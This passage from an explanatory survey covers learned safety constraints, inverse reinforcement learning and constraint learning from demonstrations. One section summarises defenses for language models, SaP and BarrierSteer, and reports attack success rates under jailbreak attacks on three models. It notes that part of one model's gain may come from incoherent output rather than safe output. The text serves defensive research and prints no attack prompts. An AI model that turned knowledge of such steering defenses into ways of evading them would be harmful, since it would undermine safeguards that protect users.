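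Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider problems where separate tests measure performance and each constraint. A chemist, for example, can test a drug's potency, toxicity and solubility in different experiments. Approving a drug requires checking every constraint, but one failure is enough to rule it out. Their algorithm eliminates a drug for poor performance or a failed constraint, whichever is easier to show, and it needed fewer tests than existing methods on drug-discovery data. It doesn't need the drugs to have shared features, but it also can't learn about one drug by testing another. This would be a serious drawback with a long list of similar controllers.

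### Learned limits for language models

Krause's group has since applied learned constraints to language models. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe a method called SaP, short for Safety Polytope. It starts from texts labelled safe or unsafe and records the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each text. A small added layer turns these into features f, and training then fits K linear limits:

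φₖᵀf ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

Safe texts should satisfy all the limits, and unsafe texts should break at least one. The limits enclose a region with flat sides, the polytope in SaP's name. While the model writes, SaP checks its activations before each new token (a word or part of a word). If they fall outside the region, a few steps of optimisation push them back towards the nearest point inside, and the model continues from there. The model's parameters do not change.

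Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three small open models with nine kinds of attack, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. The training data came from the three attacks that worked best on each model, so the attacks used for testing included some unfamiliar types as well as new examples of familiar ones. Ministral often produced incoherent text when SaP intervened. Such text is unlikely to help an attacker, so part of Ministral's improvement may have come from making its answers incoherent rather than safe.

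SaP learns many limits at once and gets its features from the model instead of from an engineer, which removes two of ACOL's restrictions. Unlike ACOL, it learns from a fixed set of labels instead of choosing its queries, and it has no rigorous guarantee, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers have not settled how many limits a language model needs. Chen and colleagues found that the benefits levelled off at 20 to 30 limits, and that many of the limits were rarely active. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate set of limits for each of 14 categories of harm. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations so that only a few features are active at a time. On a 9-billion-parameter model, two limits worked best for 12 of the 14 categories. The total is still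 about 28, so the main benefit is that nobody has to search for the right number. They tested only how well the limits classify text, and left resistance to attacks for later work.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, object to the flat boundaries and to the optimisation that SaP runs while the model generates text. They learn curved boundaries with neural networks and correct the activations with a direct formula, which made the correction 58 to 79 times faster. Under certain assumptions, their method mathematically guarantees that the activations stay within the learned boundary, but this only helps if the boundary captures what people mean by unsafe.

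## Learning rewards and limits from demonstrations

People who struggle to rate a drive, or to say whether it breaks a limit, may still be able to show how to drive well. But watching them is often not enough for an agent. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that stands where four paths meet. The paths lead to different objects, including a carrot and a treasure, and an expert recommends the path to the carrot.

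Suppose the reward depends only on the object, and the carrot path succeeds with probability 0.9 and the treasure path with probability 0.1. The advice then makes sense if

0.9 × value of carrot ≥ 0.1 × value of treasure

so it shows only that the carrot is worth at least a ninth of the treasure. The expert may much prefer the treasure but think it too hard to reach. An agent that believes the paths are equally reliable would infer that the carrot is worth at least as much. If someone later repaired the treasure path, that agent might keep fetching carrots. To interpret the advice correctly, it has to find out how reliable the paths are, and it may have to walk them to do so.

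### The rewards that explain an expert

At NeurIPS in 2022, Lindner and colleagues presented a method for this kind of exploration called Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AceIRL). It estimates the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal, rather than committing to one explanation of the expert's behaviour.

The theory covers episodes of H steps, without discounting, in an environment with S states and A actions. A reward function r is feasible if and only if it has the form

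r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V′(s′) − L(s, a)

at every step. V(s) is the total reward the expert can still expect from state s, and V′ is the same quantity one step later. P gives the probability of each next state s′. L is zero for actions the expert takes, and for other actions it can be any loss of zero or more.

In this formula, the agent has to estimate where actions lead and which actions the expert takes. Lindner and colleagues prove that the error in the reward is at most the sum of the errors from these two estimates, weighted by the reward at stake. In the carrot example, the agent knows the expert's advice exactly, so all of its error comes from estimating where actions lead.

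Even a small error in estimating where an action leads can reverse what an agent infers about the reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the reward depends only on the place reached. Suppose the expert's action leads to place X 51% of the time and otherwise to place Y, while the alternative leads to each half the time. The expert's choice implies that X is at least as good as Y. An agent that estimates 49% instead of 51% will conclude that Y is at least as good as X. The set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior changes more smoothly if rewards can also depend on the action, as AceIRL allows.

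### How AceIRL explores

Earlier theory relied on a generative model, a simulator that lets the agent pick any state and action and see a possible next state. The agent also sees what the expert would do in the state it picked. With a generative model, engineers could place a simulated car directly on an icy bridge, but without one the car has to drive there first. AceIRL explores in rounds without a generative model.

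1. The agent computes how wrong its reward estimate could be for each state and action. This bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits.
2. It picks one reward function from its estimated feasible set and discards the policies that are clearly worse than the best one under that reward.
3. It looks for the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty about the remaining policies after the next round.
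4. It follows that policy for a fixed number of episodes, recording where its actions lead and what the expert recommends.

Like IDRL, AceIRL focuses on policies that could still be best. A simpler greedy variant explores wherever uncertainty is currently highest, whether or not a good policy would go there.

The accuracy criterion has two parts, which must both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For every reward function that truly explains the expert, the estimated set must contain one that leads to a policy at most ε worse. Every reward function in the estimated set must also be within the same tolerance of one that truly explains the expert. Without the second requirement, an agent could meet the criterion by accepting every reward function.

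In the corrected version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues prove that AceIRL meets this criterion with a number of samples on the order of, at most, the smaller of

H⁵R²SA / ε² and H⁴R²SA·e² / (g²ε²)

ignoring logarithms. R is the largest reward for one step, e is the error bound before the last round, and g measures how much worse the alternatives are than the best action. The first expression is the same as their bound for sampling evenly with a generative model. Halving ε quadruples it, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32. The second can be smaller when the best actions stand out clearly and the agent updates its plan often.

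The experiments used small environments and a simulated expert. The table gives the average number of samples needed to bring regret below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. AceIRL used 50 episodes per round.

| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| Greedy variant | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Two methods with a generative model | 1,560 and 1,900 | 1,120 and 1,980 |

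In Four Paths, a version of the carrot problem, AceIRL needed about six or seven times as many samples as the methods that could sample any state, even though the worst-case bounds grow at the same rate. Its advantage over random exploration depended on frequent replanning. With 200 episodes per round, it needed 16,160 samples, not much fewer than random exploration did.

AceIRL had no real advantage over random exploration in two other tests. In randomly generated environments it needed 21 samples and random exploration needed 22. In a gridworld it needed 48 and random exploration needed 45. Random exploration probably reaches everything important quickly in such small problems, so planning helps little.

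### How hard the problem is

Lindner and colleagues left open whether inferring a reward is inherently harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Metelli and colleagues proved the first general lower bound for estimating the feasible set. Even with a generative model, any method needs at least on the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

samples in the worst case, and sampling evenly achieves this apart from logarithms. The extra S arises because the agent must know where each action leads accurately enough for any reward that might explain the expert. AceIRL's bound has only one factor of S, but this is not a contradiction, because Metelli and colleagues use a stricter criterion that compares the whole sets of rewards.

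Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, extend the result to agents that have to explore. They prove a lower bound of the same form on the number of episodes needed to judge whether given reward functions fit the expert. The same rate applies to reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores before learning the reward. In the worst case, judging whether rewards fit an expert therefore takes about as much exploration as preparing for any possible reward.

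AceIRL's accuracy criterion has also drawn criticism. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) construct pairs of problems that are identical by AceIRL's measure but have reward sets that are far apart by the paper's own measure. They say this happens because AceIRL's measure doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated environment. Their algorithm meets a stronger criterion in about as many episodes as they calculate for AceIRL. It deliberately underestimates rewards where data are scarce, so that a policy cannot look good merely because the agent knows little about it.

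When an agent learns only from recordings of the expert, without exploring, Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers only the situations the expert visits. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a related limit on what can be learned from fixed data. Recordings allow a learner to find one set that lies inside the feasible set and another that contains it, but no tighter ones.

A more basic obstacle for a car is that it has infinitely many states, because positions and speeds are continuous. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of expert samples needed to learn the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the environment has a simple linear structure. They therefore propose testing one reward function at a time, by measuring how much return the expert would give up if it were the true one. Suppose the carrot is worth 1 and the treasure 10. The expert's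 path then earns 0.9 on average and the treasure path 1.0, so the expert gives up 0.1. A test with a tolerance of 0.2 would accept this reward function, although it lies just outside the feasible set. With linear structure, the number of samples needed for the test does not depend on the number of states, but someone has to choose the reward functions to test.

### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

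All these methods assume that the expert simply maximises a reward. Careful drivers also respect limits, and Krause and Lindner's own later work shows that this can make inferred rewards unsafe. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, model such drivers with a constrained Markov decision process. This adds one or more cost functions c₁, c₂ and so on to the usual model, each with a threshold ξ. A policy is safe if, for every cost,

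E[cⱼ(s₀, a₀) + γcⱼ(s₁, a₁) + γ²cⱼ(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ ξⱼ

Their proof uses a problem with one state and two actions. Suppose a car can take either of two residential streets, and the residents of each street accept at most half of the trips. The only safe policy is to choose at random with equal probability. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that observes this policy must give both streets the same reward, since otherwise an even split would not be optimal. But if the rewards are equal, taking the first street every time is also optimal, and it breaks the first street's limit. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, and no such policy is safe here.

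A penalty shared by several drivers does not solve the problem, even if their rewards are known. Suppose one driver likes two streets equally, another gets 1 point more from the second street, and both drivers must split their trips evenly between the streets. The penalty must be the same for both streets to keep the first driver indifferent, but then the other driver would always choose the second street.

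The proof shows that an inferred reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be unsafe. It does not show that inferred rewards are always unsafe, because the example depends on a limit on averages. If a rule bans an action outright, a driver can obey it without randomising.

### Staying among safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues' alternative, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns the limits without inferring what each driver wanted. It represents each demonstrator's policy by its feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of measured features, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies are safe, a random mixture of them is safe too, because its costs are averages of theirs. Mixing can mean choosing at random, before each trip, which driver to copy, but not steering halfway between them.

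CoCoRL permits every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Suppose x measures how fast a car drives, y measures how closely it follows others, and the true limit is x + y ≤ 5. Safe demonstrations at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a triangle. If the new goal is to maximise x + y, the best policy in the triangle is safe but scores 4, which is 1 short of the true optimum. Adding a demonstration at (3, 2) raises the best score to 5. It does not help if the goal is to maximise x alone, because the largest x in the hull is still 4.

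The flat sides of the hull become the limits of a constrained problem, which a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can solve for any new reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can safely permit anything outside the hull without further assumptions, because the true limits might coincide with its sides.

Safety requires only that the demonstrations be safe, but reaching the best safe policy requires more than that. If the demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards, they will eventually reveal every relevant corner of the true safe region. The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which is about 100 for a region with three corners and a 10% chance of falling short. With 10 features and 10 limits, there could be on the order of 100,000 corners, and the formula gives about 14 million demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the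 driving experiments needed far fewer.

### Tests in gridworlds and at an intersection

In 10 × 10 gridworlds, Lindner and colleagues limited how often the agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and with more demonstrations their return approached the best a safe policy could achieve. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including one given the demonstrators' rewards, all produced unsafe policies.

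The researchers also tested an idealised form of imitation, which picked whichever demonstrated policy best suited the new goal. It matched CoCoRL when the environment stayed the same. But when 20% of moves were random in the demonstrations and none were in the test, imitation became unsafe because the same actions had different results. CoCoRL instead planned a new policy within the limits it had learned.

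The second set of tests used a simulated four-way intersection with synthetic demonstrations. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the car then had to go straight. In another, the demonstrators drove in cautious traffic, and the car then had to drive in aggressive traffic. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high returns and stayed safe. Crashes also lowered the reward, and inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them, but it broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. Imitation did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks but much worse on the new task, and it was unsafe in the aggressive traffic.

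CoCoRL's safety record at the intersection depended partly on a fallback. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car then stood still before the intersection, earning a return of 0. Every policy the optimiser did find in the hull was safe. A real car would also need a fallback already known to be safe, and stopping is not safe everywhere.

The guarantee applies to a policy's expected cost, not to its cost on each trip. If the researchers estimate the feature expectations from a limited number of recordings, the basic method guarantees only that, with high probability, the policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. As with ACOL, the features must also capture what matters for safety. One unsafe demonstration can make the hull include unsafe policies. For example, adding (6, 0) to the triangle would permit a policy with x + y = 6, which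 is over the limit.

### The case for inferring a reward anyway

Most other methods for learning limits from demonstrations assume that the demonstrators' reward is known. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes one that alternates between proposing a constraint and finding the best policy that respects it. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constrained policy search is unnecessary. Methods that use it typically learn a cost c and a multiplier λ so that the expert does best under r − λc, where r is the known reward. If the learner can scale c freely, λ is redundant, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can find a suitable r − c.

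They tested this on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on where the robot could go. Their full version collected more reward before the first violation than an established constrained method, and by most measures it broke the limits less often. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and results varied a lot between runs. On one robot, violations stayed near zero even when 20% to 80% of the demonstrations were unsafe. CoCoRL is not designed to handle unsafe demonstrations.

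These results do not refute the two-street proof, because Hugessen and colleagues know the demonstrators' reward and test on the same task. Their algorithm also favours randomness, which would break the tie in the two-street example towards the safe policy. They add that the learned cost can serve as a constraint in a new task, provided the agent recalculates the multiplier.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learning an explicit cost with learning a correction added to the known reward. Their bound on the number of samples needed is lower for the correction by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9. Both are upper bounds, so this does not prove that explicit costs are inherently harder to learn. But a new reward or environment can cancel out the correction, for much the same reason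 that a fixed penalty needs retuning. Explicit costs remained safe where the critical situations in the old and new environments overlapped. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise treats explicit limits as essential for efficient transfer to new tasks.

The explicit method that Yue and colleagues analyse infers that an action breaks a limit if the expert never takes it, even though it would earn more reward than the expert's choice. This works only if the reward is known. A manufacturer that knows what its drivers were trying to achieve, and wants the car to do the same job, can reasonably use the simpler reward correction. If the drivers had different, unknown goals and the car will have new ones, CoCoRL fits better, as long as all the recorded driving was safe.
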